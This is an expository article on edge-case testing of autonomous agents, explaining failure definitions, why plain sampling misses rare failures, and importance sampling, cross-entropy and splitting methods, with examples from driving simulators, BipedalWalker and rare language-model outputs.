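# Edge-case testing of reinforcement learning, planning, language and classification agents

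## Agents, test cases and what counts as an edge case

Edge-case testing is the search for rare or unusual situations in which an automated decision-maker fails even though it does well on average. Engineers use it on software that drives cars, steers robots, sorts text and books flights. An average score almost inevitably hides these failures. If a walking robot falls on one course in sixty, its average barely changes and doesn't show which courses made it fall.

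The software comes in four kinds. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error in a simulator, rewarding good outcomes and penalising bad ones until the agent behaves well. In a planning problem, someone writes down the rules of a small world in advance, such as which moves a delivery truck can make, and the agent has to reach a goal from a given start. Traditional planners search for a sequence of moves, but a learned planning agent returns the next action without a search when a program calls it on the current state (Eniser, 2022). A classifier assigns a label to one input, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. A language agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a flight database or a payment system.

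### Episodes and single answers

Most of the theory rests on the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a task that an agent carries out step by step. It has four parts:

- a set $S$ of states, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set $A$ of actions;
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$;
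- a reward function $R(s, a)$, a number that scores each action.

The next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Reinforcement learning adjusts $\pi$ to maximize the expected value of $\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

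A planning agent fits this model directly. A language agent fits it more loosely, with the conversation and the contents of the database as the state and messages and tool calls as the actions, and it usually reads only part of the state. A classifier is the degenerate case, since it receives one state, takes one action and stops.

A test of a classifier consists of one input and one output. To test a sequential agent, the tester usually sets the environment to an initial state, lets the agent act until the run ends, and passes the final state to a test oracle, a procedure that decides whether the outcome is wrong (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024, *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*). The starting conditions are called the configuration, and the run that follows is called the episode. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*,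 distinguish the configuration from the agent's input. The agent receives a new input at every step, but the tester changes nothing after the first action, because intervening would make the scene unrealistic.

Much early work came close to testing each decision separately, as one would with a classifier. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) found that most verification of neural networks concerned single calls. But a single bad decision often does no harm. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) measured this in *MDPFuzz*, using a reinforcement learning agent that had won a track of a competition in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They ran the agent 1,000 times from random starts, with 100 frames per run, and forced the steering hard left or hard right in some randomly chosen frames. The car never crashed when one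 frame per run was corrupted. Collisions ended 2.3% of runs when 10% of frames were corrupted, and only 11.5% when half were. Their program found 164 collisions by changing only the vehicles' starting positions.

The experiment covers only random errors, and someone who deliberately turned the wheel at the worst moments would probably cause more crashes. But it shows why an odd decision is a poor definition of failure for an agent that can recover. The same applies to a booking agent that looks up the wrong flight, notices the mistake and books the right one.

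How much a failing configuration matters depends on how often it would turn up. Write $D(c)$ for the operating distribution, the frequency with which each configuration $c$ would occur in real use. The failure rate in use is then

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_c D(c)\,\Pr(\text{failure} \mid c, \pi).$$

The second factor is 0 or 1 if the simulator is deterministic. Some testers fix the random seed to make it so, but this is not always possible. Mazouni and Gotlieb point out that in CARLA, the other vehicles go in a random direction at intersections, which the tester cannot control. The same configuration can therefore pass in one run and fail in the next.

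The tester also partly chooses the set of possible configurations. Mazouni and Gotlieb describe a CARLA test with 406 numbers, while *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) uses 66. For Lunar Lander, a small spacecraft-landing task, Mazouni and Gotlieb hold the landscape fixed and vary only the two components of the initial push, so their tests cannot find failures that occur only on a different landscape.

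### Rare, difficult, unfamiliar, failing

Writers on edge cases tend to conflate four ideas: rarity, difficulty, being outside the training distribution, and failure. Rarity depends on the operating distribution. Difficulty depends on the task and is best measured across many agents. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, selects configurations that are confirmed solvable but are difficult for several policies. Whether a configuration is outside the training distribution depends on the data or experience from which the agent learned. Failure describes how one agent performs on one configuration.

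Rarity, difficulty and unfamiliarity to the agent often occur separately. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2019) gives the example of an aircraft suddenly entering the camera image, which a prediction system would not have expected but which is almost always irrelevant to the driving task. Dense rush-hour traffic is hard to drive in, but it is common and appears in any reasonable training set. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives examples of things that are common but unfamiliar to the system, such as high-visibility vests for a car whose training routes avoided construction zones.

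The remaining case is failure without any of the other three. School buses are a near example, since they are ordinary and stopping for one is not a subtle manoeuvre. Koopman points to a March 2026 report in *Wired* about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's driverless cars to stop for them. Difficulty also does not reliably predict failure. Lin and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that an agent can pass a hard configuration and then fail an easier one.

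Rarity is only meaningful for kinds of situation, such as frozen roads or two obstacles in close succession, because in a space of a billion equally likely configurations every exact configuration is rare, including the ordinary ones. The tester has to decide where one kind of situation ends and the next begins.

Koopman's own definition deliberately merges some of these distinctions. He counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, however common it is on the road, and takes any mistake by a driverless car without an equipment defect as proof that it met one. This is a good reply to companies that dismiss a crash as a freak event. It is less useful to a tester, because it assumes that the agent fails only where its training data were sparse, which is something the tests are supposed to establish. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*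 (2025) also defines corner cases relative to the training data, so a situation stops being one as soon as someone adds it to the data. If the school-bus report is right, an agent can keep failing in a situation even after it has been added.

### "Edge case" and "corner case" in driving safety

Standards bodies have tried, with mixed results, to distinguish edge cases from corner cases. The British Standards Institution's industry vocabulary, *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), defines an edge case as a rare but plausible value of a single parameter, and a corner case as a rare but plausible combination of two or more independent values. A frozen road would be an edge case. Koopman's stop-sign example fits the definition of a corner case. A stop sign and a person with a hand on a signpost are both ordinary, but if the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car must stay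 put until the worker turns the sign around.

An older pair of definitions, from the 2019 standard DIN SAE SPEC 91381, is based on the system's capability as well as rarity. As reproduced in Connected Automated Driving's *Padlet Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021), the standard defines a corner case as a rare combination of values that challenges the system, although the system can handle each value alone. An edge case challenges the system through an extreme value or the mere presence of some parameter. BSI's definition of a corner case was similar at first, but the version history in its *Corner case* (2020) shows that the June 2020 revision dropped the January definition's mention of the system's capabilities. Establishing whether a combination challenges a particular car requires a test, while its rarity can be checked from traffic statistics.

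Outside the standards, usage is looser. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, found that many papers treat the terms as synonyms. It also reports another convention, under which a corner case counts as an edge case only if its combination of conditions is both uncommon and novel. Kalisvaart (2021), in *Introducing Edge Cases*, plots how often a scenario occurs against its complexity or risk, with examples ranging from a pedestrian on a crosswalk to an obstructed crossing with a cyclist overtaking. The chart is intuitive, but it could lead readers to assume that hard situations are always uncommon.

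Regulators may avoid the argument over what counts as an edge case. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The draft guidance on those rules, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, covers performance in "nominal, critical, and failure situations".

For testing, it is most useful to define an edge case broadly, as a possible situation that is rare or near the limits of what the agent was built for, and in which the agent may fail. The situation can involve one unusual value or several. Failure only has to be possible, because testers must choose cases before they know the results.

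### One test from start to finish

BipedalWalker is a simulated two-legged robot that has to cross a strip of uneven ground. It is a toy problem, but it makes a good example because researchers have used it in many testing papers.

The configuration is a vector of 15 numbers that describes the ground. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each number is 0, 1, 2 or 3, for flat ground, a pit, steps or a stump. Pang and colleagues, whose set-up later papers copied, keep the first stretch flat and put flat ground between any two obstacles, so that an optimal policy could always get across and any fall is, in principle, an avoidable failure.

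The episode begins with the robot standing at the left end, knees slightly bent. At each step the policy receives 24 numbers, which the Farama Foundation's *Bipedal Walker* page lists: the angle and speeds of the body, the positions and speeds of the joints, whether each leg touches the ground, and ten distance readings from a simulated lidar. They don't include the robot's coordinates or the 15-number vector, so the policy has to handle each obstacle as it comes into range. The policy returns four numbers between −1 and 1, the motor speeds at the hips and knees. The simulator moves the robot, gives a small reward for forward progress, deducts a little for motor effort, and repeats. If the body touches the ground, the episode ends with a penalty of 100 points.

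The oracle then determines whether the test failed. Kang and colleagues count a failure if the robot falls within 300 steps. A robot that stands still for 300 steps passes, and so does one that falls at step 301. The oracle checks only for falls and not for whether the robot got anywhere, which the reward does measure.

Kang and colleagues put the failure rate of their walker, a neural network with about 690,000 weights, at 1.6% on random configurations. Random testing got through some 445,000 episodes in twelve hours, or roughly a tenth of a second each. With four values in each of 15 places there are about 1.07 billion possible courses, so trying them all at that pace would take more than three years. (Kang and colleagues describe the vector as continuous, in which case nobody could try them all.)

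### The same three questions in other domains

For any other system, a tester has to determine what the configuration is, what counts as failure, and what resources one test uses. The planning example in the table is Taxi, an 18-by-13 grid world from Mazouni and Gotlieb's study. The driving figures come from Kang and colleagues.

| System | Configuration | Failure | Cost per test |
|---|---|---|---|
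| Driving simulator (CARLA) | 66 numbers: route, weather, starting state of the tested car, positions of other vehicles | Collision, or no arrival within 200 steps | About 18 seconds |
| Planning problem (Taxi) | Positions of taxi and passenger, and the destination | Hitting a wall, or an illegal action such as a drop-off with nobody aboard | A fraction of a second; more if the tester must also compute a better plan for comparison |
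| Sentiment classifier | One sentence or review | Wrong label | Milliseconds |
| Booking agent | Customer's request, company rules, contents of the database | Wrong final record, such as a refund that the rules forbid | Seconds to minutes, plus a fee for every model call |

The time each test takes largely determines how testers choose test cases. Classifiers run quickly enough that a tester can waste some runs. Driving tests take 18 seconds each, so twelve hours allows only about 2,400 episodes, and the first task is to generate configurations worth running.

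The second is to judge the outcomes. An oracle can easily detect a crash, but Eniser notes that traffic can make a crash unavoidable, in which case it is not evidence of a bug in the policy.

The third task is to work out what the results imply, and a raw count of failures is misleading. Kang and colleagues tested the same walker with three methods. Distinct failures were exposed by 1.8% of random tests, 3.3% of tests from MDPFuzz, which randomly alters earlier configurations and keeps the promising ones, and 5.6% of tests from a method that also looks for varied behaviour. None of these percentages is the walker's failure rate in use. Estimating that rate requires weighting the configurations by how often each occurs in operation.

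## Why random testing misses rare failures, and how to estimate their probability

The most direct way to measure a failure rate is to draw configurations from the operating distribution, run an episode from each and count the failures. This method, called plain Monte Carlo sampling, is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average over many repetitions. It also requires no knowledge of how the agent works. But when failures are rare, it needs many episodes, because almost all of them end in success and each additional success barely changes what the tester knows.

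### What plain sampling costs

Suppose that the agent fails with probability $p$ in each episode, independently of the others. The probability that $n$ episodes pass without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

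If $n$ tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. A CARLA tester can run 2,400 episodes in twelve hours, and even if all of them passed, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 800 by this bound.

To measure the rate and not merely bound it, the tester needs failures. The number of failures in $n$ episodes has variance $np(1-p)$, so the estimated rate has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative error:

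$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pn}}.$$

For small $p$, the relative error is about $1/\sqrt{pn}$, where $pn$ is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, however many tests it takes to find them.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand but fell about once in 110,000 episodes. The table compares this rate with figures for BipedalWalker and deaths on American roads.

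| System | Failure rate | Needed for a 95% chance of seeing one failure | Needed for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | 1.6% of episodes | 186 episodes (18 seconds) | 6,150 episodes (10 minutes) |
| Simulated humanoid | 1 in 110,000 episodes | 330,000 episodes (10 days) | 11 million episodes (320 days) |
| US road traffic, 2013 | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 9.2 billion miles |

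Training the humanoid took fewer than 300,000 episodes, so a tester who wanted to be 95% sure of seeing a single fall would have to run the agent for longer than it had trained. Someone who stopped after 110,000 episodes would see no fall at all with probability 37%. (Uesato and colleagues write that even $2/p$ episodes would more likely than not reveal nothing, but their own formula puts that chance at $e^{-2}$, or 14%.)

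The road figures follow *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. *Driving to Safety* considers a fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. The fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% at 95% confidence, which is nearly the same as a 10% relative error, would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Injuries need far fewer miles because they are more common. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to match that rate.

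These calculations also assume that the agent stays fixed. A software update creates a new policy, and strictly speaking, the miles driven before the update are evidence only about the old policy.

### The curse of rarity

In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, a 2024 comment in *Nature Communications*, Liu and Feng argue that rarity is a problem for training as well as testing. At each step of training a neural network, the program averages over a batch of data to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network's weights. Let $Y$ be one data point's contribution to one component of the gradient. Liu and Feng divide the data into ordinary events $A$ and safety-critical events $B$, where $B$ has a very small probability $\rho$.

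Their theorem compares two estimates of the gradient. The usual one averages $Y$ over the whole batch. The filtered one replaces $Y$ by zero for every ordinary event. If ordinary events contribute nothing on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[Y \cdot 1_A] = 0$, both estimates have the same mean, and the filtered one has no more variance than the usual one. To say how much less, Liu and Feng assume that the squared gradient is independent of whether the event is critical:

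$$\mathbb{E}[Y^2 \cdot 1_B] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2].$$

The result then takes one line:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y \cdot 1_B) = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mathbb{E}[Y]^2 \le \rho\left(\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mathbb{E}[Y]^2\right) = \rho\,\mathrm{Var}(Y).$$

The usual estimate has at least $1/\rho$ times the variance of the filtered one. Liu and Feng write this factor as $10^r$, where $r = -\log_{10}\rho$ is the "rarity", and conclude that the variance grows exponentially with rarity. The growth is exponential only because rarity is measured on a logarithmic scale, and the factor is the familiar $1/p$ of plain sampling.

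For example, suppose that $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random in ordinary driving and always $+1$ in the one moment in a million that is critical. The mean gradient is then one millionth, while the noise has size 1. The usual estimate needs $10^{12}$ data points before the noise shrinks to the size of the signal, while the filtered estimate needs a million. If $Y$ is instead exactly zero in ordinary driving, the two estimates are identical and filtering gains nothing. So the theorem depends on ordinary data being noisy, not merely uninformative.

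Liu and Feng argue that independence holds roughly at the start of training, when the network's weights are random, and that neither condition has to hold exactly in practice. The argument seems weaker later in training, since a network that has mastered ordinary driving would usually have small gradients on it. Deciding what belongs in $B$ is also hard. Liu and Feng (2022), in the preprint *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, point out that the network has to learn from near misses, in which the car did the right thing, as well as from crashes. The uneventful first part of a recording that ends in a crash may contain nothing useful.

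The preprint also distinguishes rarity from the older curse of dimensionality, mathematician Richard Bellman's term for the exponential growth of a space's volume with the number of variables. Approximating an unknown smooth function of $d$ variables to within $\epsilon$ can take on the order of $(1/\epsilon)^d$ evaluations on a grid. Rarity can make estimation difficult even with a single variable, and the relative-error formula above does not contain the number of variables. In driving, the two problems compound each other. The variance of importance sampling, the standard remedy for rarity, can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why many driving tests that use it cover only short scenes with few other road users. Deep learning handles many variables well, but it needs examples of failures, which are scarce when failures are rare.

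Some of the background in both versions is out of date. The 2024 version says that cars that drive themselves without human backup under set conditions are not commercially available. Waymo now carries paying passengers in such cars, and commercial fleets collect miles faster than test fleets. On Kalra and Paddock's schedule, 2,500 cars would cover 275 million miles in six months. But the public would already be riding in those cars, and Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could demonstrate beforehand.

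### Importance sampling

Importance sampling concentrates the tests where failures are likely and then corrects for having done so. The tester draws configurations from a distribution $q$ of their own choosing, called the proposal, in place of the operating distribution $D$. Each outcome then receives the weight $D(c)/q(c)$. If $F_i$ is 1 when episode $i$ fails and 0 when it succeeds, the estimate is

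$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{D(c_i)}{q(c_i)}\,F_i .$$

If $f(c)$ is the probability that the agent fails from configuration $c$, the expected value of one term is $\sum_c q(c)\,\frac{D(c)}{q(c)}\,f(c) = \sum_c D(c) f(c)$, which is the true failure rate $p$. The estimate is therefore unbiased as long as the proposal gives nonzero probability to every configuration from which the agent can fail.

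The choice of proposal decides how much the estimate varies. Because $F_i^2 = F_i$, the variance of one term is

$$\sum_c \frac{D(c)^2 f(c)}{q(c)} - p^2 .$$

Only the sum depends on $q$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is never smaller than $\left(\sum_c D(c)\sqrt{f(c)}\right)^2$, and it reaches that minimum when

$$q^*(c) \propto D(c)\sqrt{f(c)} .$$

Because of the square root, a configuration that is 10,000 times more likely to fail than an equally common one gets only 100 times as many tests.

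In a deterministic simulator, $f$ is always 0 or 1, so the square root makes no difference and the optimal proposal is the operating distribution restricted to the failures. Renganathan and Booth (2026) prove in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* that a single test drawn from this proposal would give $p$ exactly, because every draw fails and carries the weight $p$. Building this proposal requires already knowing $p$, but practical methods try to approximate it.

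Consider an agent with one known hard region. The region has probability 0.001 in real use, and the agent fails there with probability 0.01. Everywhere else it fails with probability $10^{-8}$. The overall failure rate is almost exactly $10^{-5}$. To find the optimal proposal, multiply each region's probability by the square root of its failure chance:

- hard region: $0.001 \times \sqrt{0.01} = 10^{-4}$;
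- everything else: $0.999 \times \sqrt{10^{-8}} \approx 10^{-4}$.

The two products are equal, so half the tests go to the hard region, with a weight of 0.002 each, and half go elsewhere, with a weight of about 2 each. The variance per test falls by a factor of about 250, from $10^{-5}$ to $4 \times 10^{-8}$. Reaching a relative error of 10% now takes 40,000 tests, compared with 10 million under plain sampling.

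Half the tests go to configurations outside the hard region, which account for only a thousandth of the risk. In a campaign of 40,000 tests, these 20,000 will almost certainly all pass. They are still worth running because a failure there would be weighted so heavily that the possibility of one makes up half of the variance.

### A proposal that misses a failure region

Suppose the tester in this example has overlooked a second hard region within the supposedly easy 99.9%, with probability 0.0005 and a failure chance of 0.02. This region adds another $10^{-5}$ to the failure rate, so the true rate is $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The proposal does not oversample the second region, and only about 10 of the 40,000 tests land in it. All ten pass with probability $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%.

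In four campaigns out of five, the tester sees about 200 failures, all in the known region, and reports a rate of $10^{-5}$ with an apparent relative error of 7%, although the true rate is twice that. In most of the other campaigns, the tester also sees one failure from the second region. It has a weight of 2, so it adds $2/40{,}000 = 5 \times 10^{-5}$ to the estimate and raises it to three times the true rate. The estimate is correct on average over all campaigns, but a tester runs only one. If the proposal had never sampled the second region, the estimate from every campaign would have been half the true rate, and more testing would not have exposed the error.

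Methods for rare failures therefore need a proposal that produces failures often and produces all the kinds that matter. The first requirement is easy to check by counting failures. The second is much harder to check, because the failures the proposal misses are not in the data.

### Learning where to look from weaker agents

The optimal proposal requires $f(c)$, which the tester doesn't know. Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, approximated it with a failure predictor, a learned model that takes a configuration and returns the probability of failure. The finished humanoid fell only once per 110,000 episodes, too rarely to train such a predictor, so they used existing records from earlier versions of the agent, which had fallen far more often. Each record contained the starting configuration, how far training had progressed, how much random noise the training program had added to the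 agent's actions, and whether the episode had failed.

The idea works best if failure probability factorises into $f(c, \text{agent}) = g(c)\,h(\text{agent})$, where $g$ describes how hard the configuration is and $h$ how weak the agent is. A version of the agent that fails a hundred times as often then supplies examples for learning $g$ a hundred times as fast. The predictor's estimate of $h$ may be badly wrong for the finished agent, but this is harmless because multiplying every prediction by the same constant changes neither the ranking of configurations nor the proposal distribution.

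Uesato and colleagues ran two experiments, each with five trained agents. In the first, the agent drove a car in the racing simulator TORCS, the configuration was a track shape described by 12 numbers, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. In the second, the configuration was the humanoid's starting pose, and the agent failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. To find a failure, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, they drew configurations from the operating distribution and kept each one with probability $\sqrt{f(c)}$, using the predictor's value for $f$, so that the kept configurations followed the proposal derived above.

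| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Median episodes to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Median episodes to find a failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Median speed-up in episodes | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Time to find a failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to find a failure, including training the predictor | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Episodes to estimate the rate within a factor of 3, plain sampling | 11,000 | 510,000 |
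| Episodes to estimate the rate within a factor of 3, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

(The estimates in the last two rows had to fall within the factor of 3 in 95% of repeated runs.)

The gain in estimating the failure rate, 14-fold for driving and 34-fold for the humanoid, is much smaller than the gain in finding a failure. A search for a failure can repeatedly test the single worst kind of configuration, which would be the best strategy if $f$ were known, but an estimate has to account for every kind of failure in proportion to its contribution to the rate.

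Uesato and colleagues also tried rerunning the configurations in which the humanoid had fallen during training. It took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure this way. For one of the five agents, the method found no failures, because the agent had learned to handle those particular poses without becoming safe in general.

The predictor also helped to choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training, 36 never fell in the plain-sampling evaluation, so it gave no basis for choosing among them. Choosing by the predictor-guided estimates gave a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by plain sampling. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so simply taking the last version would have been a poor way to choose.

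This approach assumes that weaker agents and the finished agent fail in related ways. If the finished agent has a failure mode that its predecessors lacked, or never ran long enough to reach, the predictor has no examples of it and the estimate may be too low. Uesato and colleagues had some protection against this because predictors trained on weak agents tend to overestimate risk, which is safer than underestimating it. For the humanoid, they used a predictor that compares a pose with its 32 nearest neighbours in the training records and moves towards a failure probability of one half when none of them is close, so unfamiliar poses count as risky and get tested. They also suggested running plain sampling in parallel and trusting it whenever it finds several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

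The strongest evidence that the predictor missed nothing important is a comparison of its estimates with 20 million plain episodes of the humanoid. The comparison is convincing for these two tasks, but a tester who could routinely run that many episodes wouldn't need the predictor. Later work on surrogate models still uses predictions that take little compute to choose which compute-intensive tests to run.

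### Approaching failure in stages

Two older families of methods do not use weaker agents. They need a graded score of how close an episode came to failure, such as the smallest distance between two cars.

The cross-entropy method searches a family of simple distributions, such as bell curves with different centres, for the member closest to the optimal proposal. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and minimising this divergence amounts to fitting the distribution to the failures, with each failure weighted by $D/q$. At first there are no failures to fit, so the method draws a batch, fits a new distribution to the most dangerous tenth, and draws the next batch from that distribution. It repeats this until the most dangerous tenth are real failures.

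Suppose a drone crashes when a gust from the left exceeds 4.5 standard deviations. If gusts follow a bell curve, this happens with probability $3.4 \times 10^{-6}$. In a first batch of 1,000 gusts, the strongest tenth start at about 1.3 standard deviations and average about 1.8, so the second batch is centred at 1.8. Its strongest tenth start at about 3.0, and their weighted mean gives a new centre of 3.3. The third batch includes crashes, which move the centre to 4.7. Another 1,000 gusts from this last distribution estimate the crash probability with a relative error of about 7%. Plain sampling would need 58 million gusts to achieve the same error.

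The example also shows how easily the method can miss half of the risk. If the drone crashes just as readily in gusts from the right, the true probability doubles, but the estimate doesn't change because a bell curve centred at 4.7 on the left almost never produces a strong gust from the right.

Recent versions try to reduce this danger. In *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, Gao and Karniadakis (2025) build on an improved method that replaces the hard cut-off with a smooth one, so that every sample contributes. They fit a mixture of up to 20 components, which can cover several failure regions at once, and automatically delete the redundant ones. They also add a heavy-tailed component, which produces extreme values relatively often, and gradually reduce its share as the search settles. On their test problems, this converged faster and gave more accurate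 estimates than the method it extends.

Uesato and colleagues rejected the cross-entropy method because their failure signal was pass or fail, and fitting a proposal to real failures would have taken far more than 300,000 episodes. They could perhaps have used the humanoid's lowest head height as a graded score, though it isn't clear that this would have helped, because a robot about to topple may stand as tall as one that balances well until the last moment.

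Splitting exploits the fact that many failures develop over time. The tester defines levels on the way to failure, such as a gap of 20 metres, then 10, then 5, then contact. The probability of failure is the product of the probabilities of getting from each level to the next:

$$p = p_0 \times p_1 \times \cdots \times p_{K-1}.$$

López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, who apply the idea to breakdowns in wireless networks, describe the basic algorithm:

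1. Run $M$ episodes until each reaches the first level or runs out of time.
2. Save the simulator's full state for every episode that reached the level. The fraction that did so estimates $p_0$.
3. Draw from the saved states, with repetition, until there are $M$ episodes again, and continue each with fresh randomness.
4. Repeat for every level and multiply the fractions.

The relative variance of the estimate is roughly the sum of $(1-p_k)/(p_k M)$ over the levels. For a failure with probability $10^{-6}$, using six levels with a probability of 0.1 each and 1,000 episodes per level, the relative variance is 0.054, which corresponds to a relative error of 23%. Plain sampling would need about 18 million episodes for the same precision. The formula ignores the similarity between copies of the same episode, so the real error is probably somewhat larger.

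Splitting needs a simulator that can stop, save its state and resume, which rules out physical tests. It also needs randomness during the episode. In a deterministic simulator with a deterministic policy, every copy would repeat the same run, and the tester would have to vary the starting configurations instead. If the levels are too far apart, no episode reaches the next one and the estimate is zero. If they are based only on the gap to the car in front, the method discards episodes that were heading for a collision from the side.

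### What a guarantee costs

Earlier methods used some simulator runs to train a surrogate model, a learned approximation of the simulator that takes little compute, and then used separate runs to estimate the failure rate. Renganathan and Booth use the same runs for both and update the proposal as they go. To avoid missing failure regions, they always mix some of the operating distribution into the proposal, so their method eventually tests every part of the space. An earlier method based on the same kind of surrogate could miss an isolated failure region if the first few samples happened to lie elsewhere. Renganathan and Booth prove that the proposal converges to the optimal one as the number of runs grows without limit, but the method's attraction is that it needs only hundreds of runs, which the proof does not cover.

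Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound that holds for a finite number of tests. Their proposal draws from a suspected failure region with probability $\alpha$ and from the operating distribution otherwise. No weight can then exceed $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$. With probability at least $1-\beta$, the true failure rate is at most

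$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{n}} + \frac{7\,W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\hat V$ is the variance of the weighted outcomes in the sample. If the suspected region is accurate, $\hat V$ is small and the bound approaches the true rate in proportion to $1/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for plain sampling.

They tested this on a simulated car braking behind another. They had calculated which starting conditions would be safe if the car braked at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car braked at only 3, and 0.845% of starts in the supposedly safe set led to a collision. The bound converged at nearly the predicted speed. For a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, the benefit was slight. A million tests gave an upper bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain sampling, and the true rate was about 0.0137.

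Failures in both systems occur about once in a hundred runs, and the bound is less useful when they are much rarer. In the earlier example of the overlooked region, 40,000 tests usually produced an estimate of $10^{-5}$, when the true rate was $2 \times 10^{-5}$. With weights of up to 2 and 95% confidence, the last term of the bound alone is $4.3 \times 10^{-4}$, so the bound is valid but more than twenty times the true rate. If 40,000 plain tests had found no failures, they would have given a tighter bound of $7.5 \times 10^{-5}$.

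A better formula could improve on this only up to a point. Any region that the proposal distribution doesn't favour gets at most its ordinary share of the tests, so all $n$ tests have at least a 5% chance of missing a failure region with total probability $3/n$. A guarantee that holds wherever the failures lie must allow for this, which leads back to the $3/n$ rule. Importance sampling can estimate a rate of one in a million from a few thousand tests, but the estimate can be trusted only under some assumption about where the failures are.

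### Rare outputs of language models

A language model may fail on one run and succeed on another with the same input, because the program that runs it draws each token, a word or part of a word, from a probability distribution. Each prompt therefore has its own failure probability $f(c)$, which may matter even if it is very small. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a billion people run agents, a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times.

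A good proposal is hard to design for a language model. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, chooses among 50,257 tokens at every step, so it has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token outputs. The weight of an output is the product of one ratio per token, so small discrepancies multiply. If the proposal is off by 10% in the same direction at each of 50 tokens, the weight is off by a factor of 117.

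Yang and colleagues use an altered copy of the model as the proposal. In each of 300 rounds, they draw 128 outputs from the copy and adjust its parameters to increase a guide score, a smooth quantity that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. A penalty keeps the copy's token probabilities close to the original's, and its strength depends on how uneven the importance weights have become. When training ends, they draw new outputs from the copy and weight each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

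Checking the results required events whose true probability could be calculated. Most of the 319 events had the form "this token appears somewhere in the output". For each ordinary output, one can add up the probabilities that the model assigns to the token at each step until it first appears. The average of these sums equals the event's probability, and this average is precise even if the token never appears in the outputs.

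For 50-token outputs from GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability, while plain sampling needed 92 million. Even including the training of the copy, the method used about 950 times less compute. With only 128 samples, for events rarer than $10^{-7}$, the typical 95th-percentile error was a factor of about 15, which is crude but enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion.

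The advantage was smaller for more complicated events. When three given tokens had to appear in a fixed order, the saving was at most 35-fold after accounting for training, and when they could appear in any order, it was at most 11-fold. For events more common than about one in 10,000, training the copy took more compute than it saved.

Yang and colleagues describe several other approaches. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a limited number of queries to the risk at larger scale. Wu and Hilton estimate how often random inputs lead a model to produce a given token. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations and report 10- to 20-fold efficiency gains for harmful outputs with probabilities around $10^{-4}$, but their method requires existing examples of the behaviour. Yang and colleagues also tested a method by Dorman and colleagues that changes outputs step by step. It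 worked for moderately rare events but found none rarer than about $10^{-5}$.

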